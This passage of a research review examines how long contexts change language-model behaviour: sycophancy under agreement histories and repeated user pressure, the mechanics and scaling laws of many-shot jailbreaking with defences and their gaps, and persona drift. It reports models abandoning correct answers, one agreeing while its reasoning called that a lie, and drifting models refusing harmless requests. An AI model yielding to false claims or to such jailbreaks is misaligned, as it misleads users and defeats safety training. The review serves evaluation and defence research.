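Every model gave in most often after a history of agreement and least often after a history of correction. Prasad calls this the behavioural ratchet. The odds of giving in were 1.8 to 2.8 times as high after agreement as after correction, and the effect was no weaker in the larger models.

Compared with neutral chat, a history of agreement did more harm in the three larger models, with odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.84, than in the three smaller ones, where it was only slightly worse. In the smaller models, most of the gap between histories of agreement and histories of correction came from the protective effect of corrections. Qwen 72B's rate rose by 4.4 points over neutral chat and Qwen 7B's by 2.2, so the larger model was affected more in percentage points as well as in odds.

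This fits the running-sum experiments, in which larger models were at least as likely as smaller ones to continue a pattern of their own mistakes. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the difference in points between them could be due to chance. Neutral chat also affects Qwen 7B unusually. In 3,786 further trials on nearly empty windows, Prasad found that the model's early jump in sycophancy occurred only with neutral filler, which leaves less room for agreement to look worse by comparison.

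In another experiment, with 4,140 trials, Prasad tested whether corrections could undo the effect. Prasad filled half the window and inserted exchanges in which the model corrected the user. One correction lowered sycophancy in the large models, while the small models needed five to ten. The large models were much less sycophantic to begin with, so they had less to recover from. But if larger models pick up patterns faster, we would expect them to respond more quickly to both their own agreement and their own corrections.

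The corrections don't have to dominate the conversation to reduce sycophancy. In 4,799 trials that mixed the kinds of filler in seven proportions, sycophancy changed smoothly with the mix. Prasad reports strong protection when only 10% of the exchanges were corrections, which is about four or five of the 40 to 50 exchanges in each trial. Corrections may work less well in real conversations, because the filler in the trials came from ten templates of each kind, which repeated about six times in a full window. A real user may also dispute a correction, or stop using a chatbot that keeps making them.

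A company that relies on a small proxy model could therefore wrongly conclude that an agreeable history is almost as harmless as neutral chat. It could also conclude that the chatbot needs many corrections to recover, when a larger model needs only one.

### Knowing about the user

Prasad's filler contains no information about the user, so it can't show how knowing about the user affects a model's agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of one of 953 invented users to get the model to agree. Before each message, the model received a profile of the user, a long conversation, both or neither. The table gives the average change across 14 models.

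| Text before the user's message | Change without a profile | Extra change from adding the user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | +7.0 points |
| Analytical conversation | −1.5 points | +3.9 points |
| The user's own conversation | +1.7 points | +1.8 points |
| Another person's conversation | +2.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Mixed, about 10% personal | +2.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Mixed, about 50% personal | +2.6 points | +1.8 points |

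A single paragraph about the user had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement in every model. A profile of someone else had no clear effect, so the information had to match the person. However, the researchers wrote the messages to suit these users and describe the experiment as a stress test, so it doesn't show how often memory causes failures in ordinary use.

Personal conversation seems to work differently, because another person's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own. That increase can't have come from knowledge of the user, so the model may have been responding to the personal tone or to the kind of relationship the conversation suggested. Conversations in which about 10% of the text was personal had as much effect as those with 50%.

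Longer context also weakened the effect of the profile. The profile added 7 points when it came directly before the message, 3.9 when 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation came between them, and only 1.8 when the user's own conversation did. Even including the effect of the conversation itself, the total increase was smaller than with the profile alone. The first message of a new chat, just after a stored profile, can therefore be riskier than the hundredth, which an evaluator would miss by assuming that the longest prompt is always the worst case.

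The students' chats support the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues had a model condense each chat into a much shorter memory profile. The profiles raised sycophancy more than the full chats did in three models, by 45 points compared with 12 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 compared with 2 in Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 compared with 4 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. In Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, sycophancy clearly increased with the full chats but did not change significantly with the profiles. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

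Developers don't publish the size of most of these models, so neither study can show how the effect of personal knowledge changes with size. The effect varied widely between models, though, with the matched profile adding 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. Part of that range is a floor effect, because some models almost never agreed inappropriately. On a seven-step scale of agreement, models with low failure rates often moved from mild challenge to neutrality, which a yes-or-no measure doesn't count. Anyone testing such a model should look at the scale as well as the failure rate.

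### Challenging an answer the model has already given

Users often challenge a model after it has given the right answer. *Why LLMs Give In* compared these multi-turn challenges with single-turn prompts, in which the user states the false claim in the opening question. It used 500 medical questions and varied the user's claimed profession, the evidence offered and whether the model's instructions included the verified answer. With five models and ten repetitions, it ran 1.2 million trials. The odds ratios in the table compare the multi-turn odds with the single-turn odds.

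| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.37% | 8.64% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 4.50% | 14.12% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.84% | 9.45% | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81% | 0.41% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15% | 2.69% | 18 |

The odds ratios rise with total size except for GPT-OSS-120B, which also judged every answer, including its own. But Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters per token, slightly fewer than the Mistral model, and the two have very different odds ratios. Qwen3's ratio is also large because its single-turn rate is close to zero, and its multi-turn rate is still the second lowest.

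The multi-turn and single-turn conditions count different failures, so the difference between their rates is not purely an effect of context. The multi-turn rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model later abandons. The single-turn rate measures how often the model adopts a false claim before it has taken a position.

The timing of the false claim reversed the effect of fake evidence. When the claim came in the opening question, citing several invented sources raised sycophancy from 1.99% to 3.08%. When it came as a challenge, the same kind of evidence lowered sycophancy from 8.69% to 5.67%. The researchers analysed the reasoning of two models, and both spent a larger share of it examining the user's claim and evidence when the claim came as a challenge, possibly because they had already worked out the medical answer.

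Sycophancy is not always worse on the second turn than on the first. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three proprietary models on questions from the same medical collection and found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. Once a model had been sycophantic, it remained so in 78.5% of cases.

### Many challenges in a row

A determined user can apply more pressure than a single challenge does. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was confident, mistaken and never persuaded. It made a new argument after each reply, for up to 25 turns, and the run ended as soon as the tested model asserted the false belief as its own view. The first three columns of figures give the share of 100 false-premise questions on which each model had failed by a given turn. The last two, calculated from the study's results, give the share of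 runs that had not yet failed but did so in each later period.

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Remaining runs that failed in turns 6–10 | Remaining runs that failed in turns 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 27% | 15% |

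Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and they are right for anyone who has to plan for persistent users. But a cumulative failure rate can't fall, so it would rise with the number of turns even if conversation length didn't affect the model. If each challenge had the same 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 19% of runs with 4 challenges and in 71% of runs with 24.

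The last two columns suggest that the risk did not keep growing. In all four models, a smaller share of the remaining runs failed in turns 11–15 than in turns 6–10. This doesn't prove that pressure becomes less effective, because the questions a model still gets right after ten turns are probably those on which it was least likely to change its answer. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could issue the same challenge after short and long conversations that contain no earlier pressure.

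Tang and colleagues also tested three versions of Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its two post-trained versions failed on 88–90% of the false premises by turn 25, but on 37% they had never given the right answer. On a second set of questions, which contained stereotypes, the same two versions failed on 44% and 62%. Gemini failed on 62% and DeepSeek on 55%, so the small model was not clearly worse than these much larger ones. But the Olmo versions were given only the ten most recent turns, and the absence of earlier pressure may have helped them.

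In models that showed their reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the failures examined. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie, but the model agreed anyway. If failures like this are common, a larger model's greater knowledge won't be enough to prevent sycophancy, because they occur even when the model has the knowledge it needs.

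Most users don't argue like this for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as nearly continuous cross-examination. Its own test uses shorter, more ordinary conversations, with five messages from the user and five replies. It scores giving in separately from sympathy, so a model can acknowledge that a user feels humiliated without agreeing that the earth is flat. The test also lets a model change its mind when the user supplies good evidence. Separating sympathy from agreement matters in long conversations because users have more time to share their feelings. A test that treats the two as the same could report an increase in warmth as an increase in sycophancy.

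A run that stops at the first failure also can't show whether the model would have recovered. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues record the turn on which a model first changes its position and how many times it changes. An evaluator can then distinguish a model that wavers once from one that gives in permanently.

### Do larger or more capable models hold out better?

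Larger models seem better at keeping a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with and without an opinion from the user. Wrong opinions overturned a smaller share of correct answers in larger models. But when a model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong one, larger models were no better at finding the correct answer.

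These were single-turn prompts, so they measure how often a model gives in at the start of a conversation, not how much a long conversation adds to that rate. But a low starting rate could explain why the rates for Prasad's large models look nearly flat in percentage points, even though most of their odds ratios are similar to those of the small models.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, claims the opposite, that more capable models drift more. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The user then disagreed with each judgment and asked the model to reconsider. Jittham's main measure is the rise in the share of reviews the model called genuine. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

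| Model | Correct at first | Rise in "genuine" verdicts | Correct answers abandoned, as a share of all reviews | As a share of answers correct at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.5% | 11 points | 18.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 4 points | 13.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 12 points | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 14 points | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 11 points | 19.5% | 31% |
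| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5% | 15 points | 27.5% | 53% |

Only the OpenAI pair, GPT-4.1 and o3, supports the claim. In the other two pairs, the more accurate model drifted less. GPT-4.1 had called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before any challenge, so that share had little room to rise, as Jittham acknowledges. Measured by odds ratio, GPT-4.1 drifted more than o3 (2.2 versus 1.6), so this pair no longer supports the claim either. o3 abandoned more correct answers, but it also started with more, and the two models abandoned almost equal shares of the answers they first got right.

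The study's figures also conflict. The text gives an average rise of 12.8 points, but the six rises in its table average 11.2. The changed answers imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, while the accuracy table shows a fall of 6.3. Both falls could be correct only if the models' first answers were much more accurate in the runs with a challenge than in the runs without one.

The main measure, the share of reviews the model called genuine, reflects agreement with the user poorly. The user always took the side opposite the model's, so a model that had called a review genuine would give in by calling it fake, which would lower the share.

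## Many-shot jailbreaking: how the number of examples and model size combine

A user can overcome a model's safety training by arguing persistently or with a single prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its post-training taught it to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a very long prompt in which an assistant appears to comply with one harmful request after another. With enough of these examples, in-context learning outweighs post-training, and the model complies with the next harmful request too.

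*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, a leading model at the time. The table gives the share of the model's responses that were harmful for each type of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
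| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

An evaluator who stopped at eight examples would have called the model safe. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. On a yes-or-no test for psychopathic traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answer almost every time.

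### A power law for harmful answers

Because failure rates near zero reveal little, Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise long before the model ever produces that answer. They expressed it as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. The NLL is 0 for a certain answer, about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%, so a lower NLL means a less safe model. On every harmful task they tried, it followed the same law:

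NLL = C × n^(−a) + K.

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the height of the curve, a is the exponent, and K is a floor that the NLL approaches however many examples the prompt contains. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log NLL = log C − a × log n.

The intercept, log C, measures how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are hardly any examples. The exponent, a, measures how quickly adding examples makes that answer more likely. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the NLL by 2^(−a), which is 0.87 for an exponent of 0.2 and 0.76 for an exponent of 0.4.

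The law describes the probability of a given answer, not the rate of harmful responses. The two are closely related for yes-or-no questions. For a detailed answer, the NLL adds up over every token and can reach the hundreds, and the model may give an equally harmful answer in other words. A fitted curve therefore shows the trend more reliably than it shows the failure rate at a particular length.

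### What post-training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the intercept and exponent changed during two common forms of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely in short prompts. The exponent did not fall, so additional examples still made harmful answers more likely as quickly as before.

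The researchers then trained models specifically to resist the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to thirty. The intercept again rose, and the exponent stayed about the same.

A higher intercept still gives some protection, because an attacker needs more examples. With K = 0, the number needed to bring the NLL down to a target T is

n = (C / T)^(1/a).

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples the attack needs by 32 if the exponent is 0.2, but only by about 5.7 if it is 0.4. The same improvement on short prompts protects a model much less if it learns quickly from context. That protection may still be enough if the required prompt no longer fits in the context window. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with other jailbreaks reduced the number of examples needed.

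### Larger models and the crossing

Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all post-trained with reinforcement learning. The exponent was larger in the larger models, meaning that they learned faster from the harmful examples. The sizes are labelled only from "tiny" to "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can relate the exponent to a number of parameters.

If a larger model has both a higher intercept and a larger exponent, it will be safer than the smaller model when the prompt contains few examples, but less safe with enough of them. The following example uses invented numbers. The small model has C = 4 and a = 0.2, the large model has C = 8 and a = 0.4, and both have K = 0. The probabilities assume a yes-or-no question with one harmful answer.

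| Examples | NLL, small model | NLL, large model | Probability of harm, small | Probability of harm, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 7% | 3% |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14% | 14% |
| 128 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 22% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 61% |

The large model is safer than the small one below 32 examples and less safe above that number, although adding examples makes both models less safe. An evaluator who tested both with up to 16 examples would rank them correctly for short prompts and wrongly for long ones. The prompts used on Claude 2.0 had roughly 340 tokens per example. At that length, 32 examples take up about 11,000 tokens and 1,024 take up about 350,000, and both fit easily in a million-token window.

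The curves cross at

n* = (C_large / C_small)^(1 / (a_large − a_small)).

The number of examples at which the curves cross is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If the large model's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the curves would cross at 1,024 examples instead of 32. An evaluator who estimates the exponents from a few short prompts could therefore establish that the curves will cross without knowing whether they cross at a prompt length that anyone uses.

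Large models tend to do better on short tests. With publicly known jailbreak templates, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. But Anil and colleagues did not report a crossing. They found that larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of harm, which suggests that they were already less safe than smaller models over much of the tested range. Their result makes a crossing plausible for a large model if post-training has raised its intercept enough.

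An appendix to the same paper points the other way. Anil and colleagues fitted a joint law for the number of examples n and the number of parameters N:

NLL = C₁ × (1 + n/n₀)^(−a) + C₂ × (1 + N/N₀)^(−b).

The first term depends only on the examples and the second only on model size. Changing the model size therefore shifts the whole curve up or down by a fixed amount without changing the exponent a. These curves cannot cross, so a short test would rank the models correctly at every length.

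The joint law fitted two harmless tests well: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). It did not fit the psychopathy test, the only harmful task in the comparison. The models came from an older series than Claude 2.0 and had at most 52 billion parameters. Since the law that would guarantee the ranking from short prompts failed on the harmful task, an evaluator can't rely on that ranking for harmful tasks just because it holds for harmless ones.

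### Treating each example as evidence

The power law is a description of the data and doesn't explain why examples have this effect. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from an explanation. They suppose that a model begins with a prior belief about which kind of text it is continuing, such as one where the assistant refuses or one where it complies, and updates that belief after each example. In its simplest form, with two kinds of text, this gives

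odds of the harmful pattern = prior odds × rⁿ,

where r measures how strongly each example favours the harmful pattern, including how efficiently the model learns from it.

Suppose that r is 1.1 and the prior odds are one in a million. The harmful pattern then becomes as likely as the safe one after about 145 examples. If further post-training cuts the prior odds to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 217 examples, only 72 more, even though the model is a thousand times safer on an empty prompt. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed, while under this law it only adds to that number. The two laws can therefore give very different estimates of how much protection post-training provides in a long context.

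Both laws fit existing data about equally well. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text, fitted each law to the first 5% of each curve, and used it to predict the rest. The average error was 4.9% of the mean probability for the Bayesian law and 6.2% for the power law. They also tested the Bayesian law on real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested another alternative, a logistic curve based partly on the number and share of harmful examples, on models that process images as well as text. It reports that the curve accurately predicted the results of attacks left out of the fitting.

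The Bayesian analysis is consistent with the power law on the effect of post-training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that the prior probability of harmful behaviour had fallen, but the model could still learn the behaviour from examples.

Results from the models trained on artificial text also suggest why size might matter. The same amount of fine-tuning changed the prior less in larger models, so suppressing an unwanted behaviour took more training. If this holds for real models, a developer who gives every size the same safety training will leave the largest one least protected. But the artificial-text models had at most 114 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest real models in the study.

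### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, and either the number of examples or the length could weaken refusals. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested these two effects separately in Llama and Qwen models in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with either a few long examples or many short ones, and put 50 clearly harmful requests to each model. The attack's success depended mainly on the total length. The topic of the examples made little difference, although Anil and colleagues had found that a variety of topics helped the attack.

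In the Llama models, harmless examples unexpectedly weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones. Meaningless filler had a similar effect, which was stronger in the larger models. Before instruction tuning, however, harmful examples clearly did more damage than harmless ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training may have taught the model to resist visibly harmful patterns but not to keep refusing in long contexts generally.

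These results don't show that length alone is enough to jailbreak a model, because most of the prompts also contained an instruction meant to weaken the model's refusals. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that irrelevant text had much less effect than text related to the request.

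The success rates Kim and colleagues measured didn't rise steadily either. With the hostile instructions, they typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law can't produce that shape because it only rises or only falls. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since Kim and colleagues counted harmful responses instead of using log-probabilities.

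In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context length without harmful examples or hostile instructions. They gave AI agents harmful tasks that required several steps with tools, such as a simulated search engine, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but to about 40% according to its results. GPT-5 continued to refuse nearly all the tasks.

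Refusals changed in opposite directions in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, but the models come from different developers, so size may not be the cause. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals.

### Why fewer refusals can mean less harm

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do what the user asked. The share of requests that end in usable harm is

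(1 − refusal rate) × success rate when the model doesn't refuse.

Context length can change both how often a model refuses and how well it can do a task. Grok 4 Fast refused less as the random text grew, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it was useless for harmful ones too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Mistral 7B, which refused less in longer contexts while its rate of harmful completions fell from 58% to 54.5%.

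A hypothetical example shows how testing a small model as a proxy for a larger one could mislead. Suppose a long context cuts the small model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 80% to 40%, and its success rate on the requests it doesn't refuse from 90% to 20%. The share of harmful requests that get a usable answer then falls from 18% to 12%. If a larger model's refusal rate falls by the same amount but its success rate stays at 90%, that share triples from 18% to 54%. Since larger models tend to keep more of their ability in long contexts, someone who tests only the small model could conclude that long contexts reduce harm when they increase it in the larger model.

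DeepSeek V3.1's score on harmless tasks fell by only about 10 points as the context grew. Its score on harmful tasks rose with up to 50,000 tokens of random text, which Hadeliya and colleagues think could reflect a slight drop in refusals. As the context approached the model's limit, refusals jumped and the harmful score returned to roughly where it had started. An evaluator can tell a loss of safety from a loss of ability by running harmless tasks of similar difficulty at each length and reporting refusals and completed harmful tasks separately.

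### Defences on small and large models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, challenged the finding that post-training can't change the exponent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitisation, which strips the user's text of the markers that separate speakers. Fine-tuning made the curve much flatter and, on some tests, removed the slope altogether. With 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the share of appropriate replies rose from 3–4% to at least 97%. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples.

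Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study. The new paper attributes the different result to training examples that covered both sanitised and ordinary attacks.

On one of the four tests the slope was still negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because it exceeds the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with a context window of 128,000 tokens, in which a 32,000-token attack would easily fit.

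Sanitisation may also seem more effective on a small model than it would on a large one. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the 8-billion-parameter model resisted some sanitised attacks only because it couldn't understand their unfamiliar format. A more capable model might recognise the pattern anyway, and they would then expect fine-tuning to matter more.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and add text to the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one example of a refusal after the user's request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

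| Model | No defence | With one refusal example | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 40-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 18-fold |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 2.4-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 2.7-fold |

The defence helped the two small open models far more than the two proprietary ones, whether the benefit is measured in percentage points or in odds. Testing it only on the small models would therefore have led to overestimates of its benefit for the proprietary ones. With the defence, the attack success rate was close to 4% for all four models. Some of these remaining successes could be errors by the automatic judge, which would hide part of the benefit for the proprietary models.

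The number of examples behind these figures is unclear. Chen and colleagues describe them as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere report that the attack success rate for Qwen without the defence rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of examples grew from 32 to 256. With the defence, the rate stayed below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen over that range. At 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% without the defence; with it, they stayed below 2.1% and 2.5%.

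The position of the added text seems to matter more than its amount. On Llama, the refusal example reduced the attack's success rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. This may explain why the success rate of an attack on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54% when Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before it. A short written warning placed both before and after the attack cut the rate to 2%.

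Chen and colleagues explain their defence by comparing the attack to fine-tuning. As they added harmful examples, the two small models' internal activity on a fixed harmful request moved steadily away from the pattern typical of harmful requests and towards that of harmless ones. They argue that each example acts like a small step of training, and that one refusal at the end acts like a step back. But their formula averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it gives the direction without explaining why more examples move the activity further.

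None of these studies tested a defence on a model with 70 billion parameters. Anil and colleagues attacked Llama 2 70B with no defence in place, and its 4,096-token window limited the number of examples. Chen and colleagues list the prompt length for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but report no attack on it. A company planning to use one of these defences on a large open model would have to test it on that model, at the full context length and against attackers who know about the defence.

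Newer models resist short versions of the attack much better. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a related attack that uses only a few examples on ten OpenAI models, and it never succeeded on six, including GPT-5-mini. It succeeded 14.9% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 1.7% on GPT-5.4. The paper concludes that size does not predict robustness, because GPT-5-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. That comparison is weak, since GPT-5-mini was tested with only 175 attempts and its true failure rate could be as high as 2.2%. A test with a few examples also mostly measures the intercept, so it can't show how fast safety would decline over the hundreds of examples that fit in these models' context windows, or whether it would decline faster in the larger model.

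## Persona drift in long conversations

A long conversation can also change a model's character, even when nobody is attacking its safety training. A chatbot instructed to teach by asking questions may start giving away the answers, and an ordinary assistant may start describing a childhood it never had. Researchers call both changes persona drift, but the tutor is leaving its assigned role and returning to the default assistant, the helpful character that post-training gives a model, while the second chatbot is moving away from that default.

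A score that tracks only how much a model has changed is a poor measure of safety, because the change can make the model safer or less safe. A model told to play a villain usually becomes safer when it slips back into its default character, but a model that leaves its default character while talking to someone in distress may become less safe.

### Do larger models drift more?

The main claim that they do comes from Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. The researchers had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, without giving either a role. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the model filled in psychological questionnaires measuring 40 traits. The table counts the traits that showed no significant change, so a higher number suggests a more stable model.

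| Model | Personality (12 traits) | Relationships (17) | Motivation (5) | Emotion (6) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

The smallest model has the highest total in all three series. Choi and colleagues conclude that size affects all four groups of traits. However, nearly all the difference comes from the relationship scales, six of which concern friendship with the conversation partner. On the other 23 traits, the counts are 8, 6 and 5 for Llama, 11 and 10 for Mixtral, and 12 and 13 for Qwen.

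The small models may look stable because they didn't take part in the conversation. When a theme called for personal experience, they often answered that they were only an AI, or explained the concept in general terms. The larger models invented regrets, achievements and memories, which then stayed in the context. A model that gives the same disclaimer after 12 themes and after 36 will score as perfectly stable on a friendship questionnaire, but, as with a floor effect, it had no persona to lose in the first place. Choi and colleagues recognise that the small models were explaining concepts as an AI instead of joining the conversation, but still treat the counts as evidence about size.

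An evaluator can check for this by recording how often each model answers as a participant and comparing stability only among those answers. Otherwise, a small proxy model could pass a drift test by declining to talk about itself, while a larger model that readily makes up a life story could fail.

A change that isn't statistically significant may also be real. The test can miss a large change if conversations vary a lot and detect a tiny one if they all change in the same direction. When Choi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a detailed persona, its count rose from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the type of persona. But they ran only 10 conversations per type instead of 20, which made changes harder to detect. GPT-4o's count went from 5 to 2 or 6 under the same design, so the smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain Llama's increase.

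The first questionnaire came after the 12th theme, so a model that invented a life story during the first theme and kept to it would look stable.

### Assigned roles fade, but less in larger models

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Persistent Personas?*, which tested how well models keep to a role. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

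The models gradually lost their assigned characters and answered more as they did without a role. In conversations about ordinary tasks, role-play quality was significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, it became significantly worse only in the final rounds. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from answers without a role had fallen by 41%. The conversations filled less than three-quarters of each model's context window, so text dropping out of the window can't explain the loss.

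As the roles faded, the models refused harmful requests more often. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, answered a question about how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused. However, after long interviews the models also refused harmless requests more often. In another role, the same model at first helped plan a fictional massacre scene for a television show, but later refused.

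Larger models lost less of their assigned character. In a regression with three size steps, each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points and the rise in refusals of harmful requests by about 9 points. The role made less difference to the larger models' refusals overall, so they probably had fewer lost refusals to recover.

But the size steps are crude. The top step contains only Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not published. The two Nemotron models build on different versions of Llama. The larger Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters in total but uses only 3 billion per token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model it is compared with. Only the Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, allow a straightforward comparison by size.

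The two studies measured different kinds of drift, so both could be right. Larger models may be better at playing a character. If so, they would invent a fuller character when none is assigned, as in the first study, and keep to an assigned one for longer, as in the second. Neither study tested this explanation.

Assigned roles still fade in recent models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The table gives the average rating at the start and end of each 28-turn conversation, in which the student had half the turns. Each row covers 200 conversations.

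| Help given during the conversation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full role description again, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Specific corrections, when the rating had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 |

For the last row, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first few turns and wrote an instruction to correct the difference. Even these corrections didn't completely stop the decline. Some of the decline may be due to the topic, because a student who has finished describing a difficult lesson has fewer chances to show symptoms.

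### Does the model stop attending to its instructions?

Attention decay is one explanation for why models drift from their assigned roles. An operator usually assigns a role in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. As the conversation grows, the model may give those instructions a smaller share of its attention.

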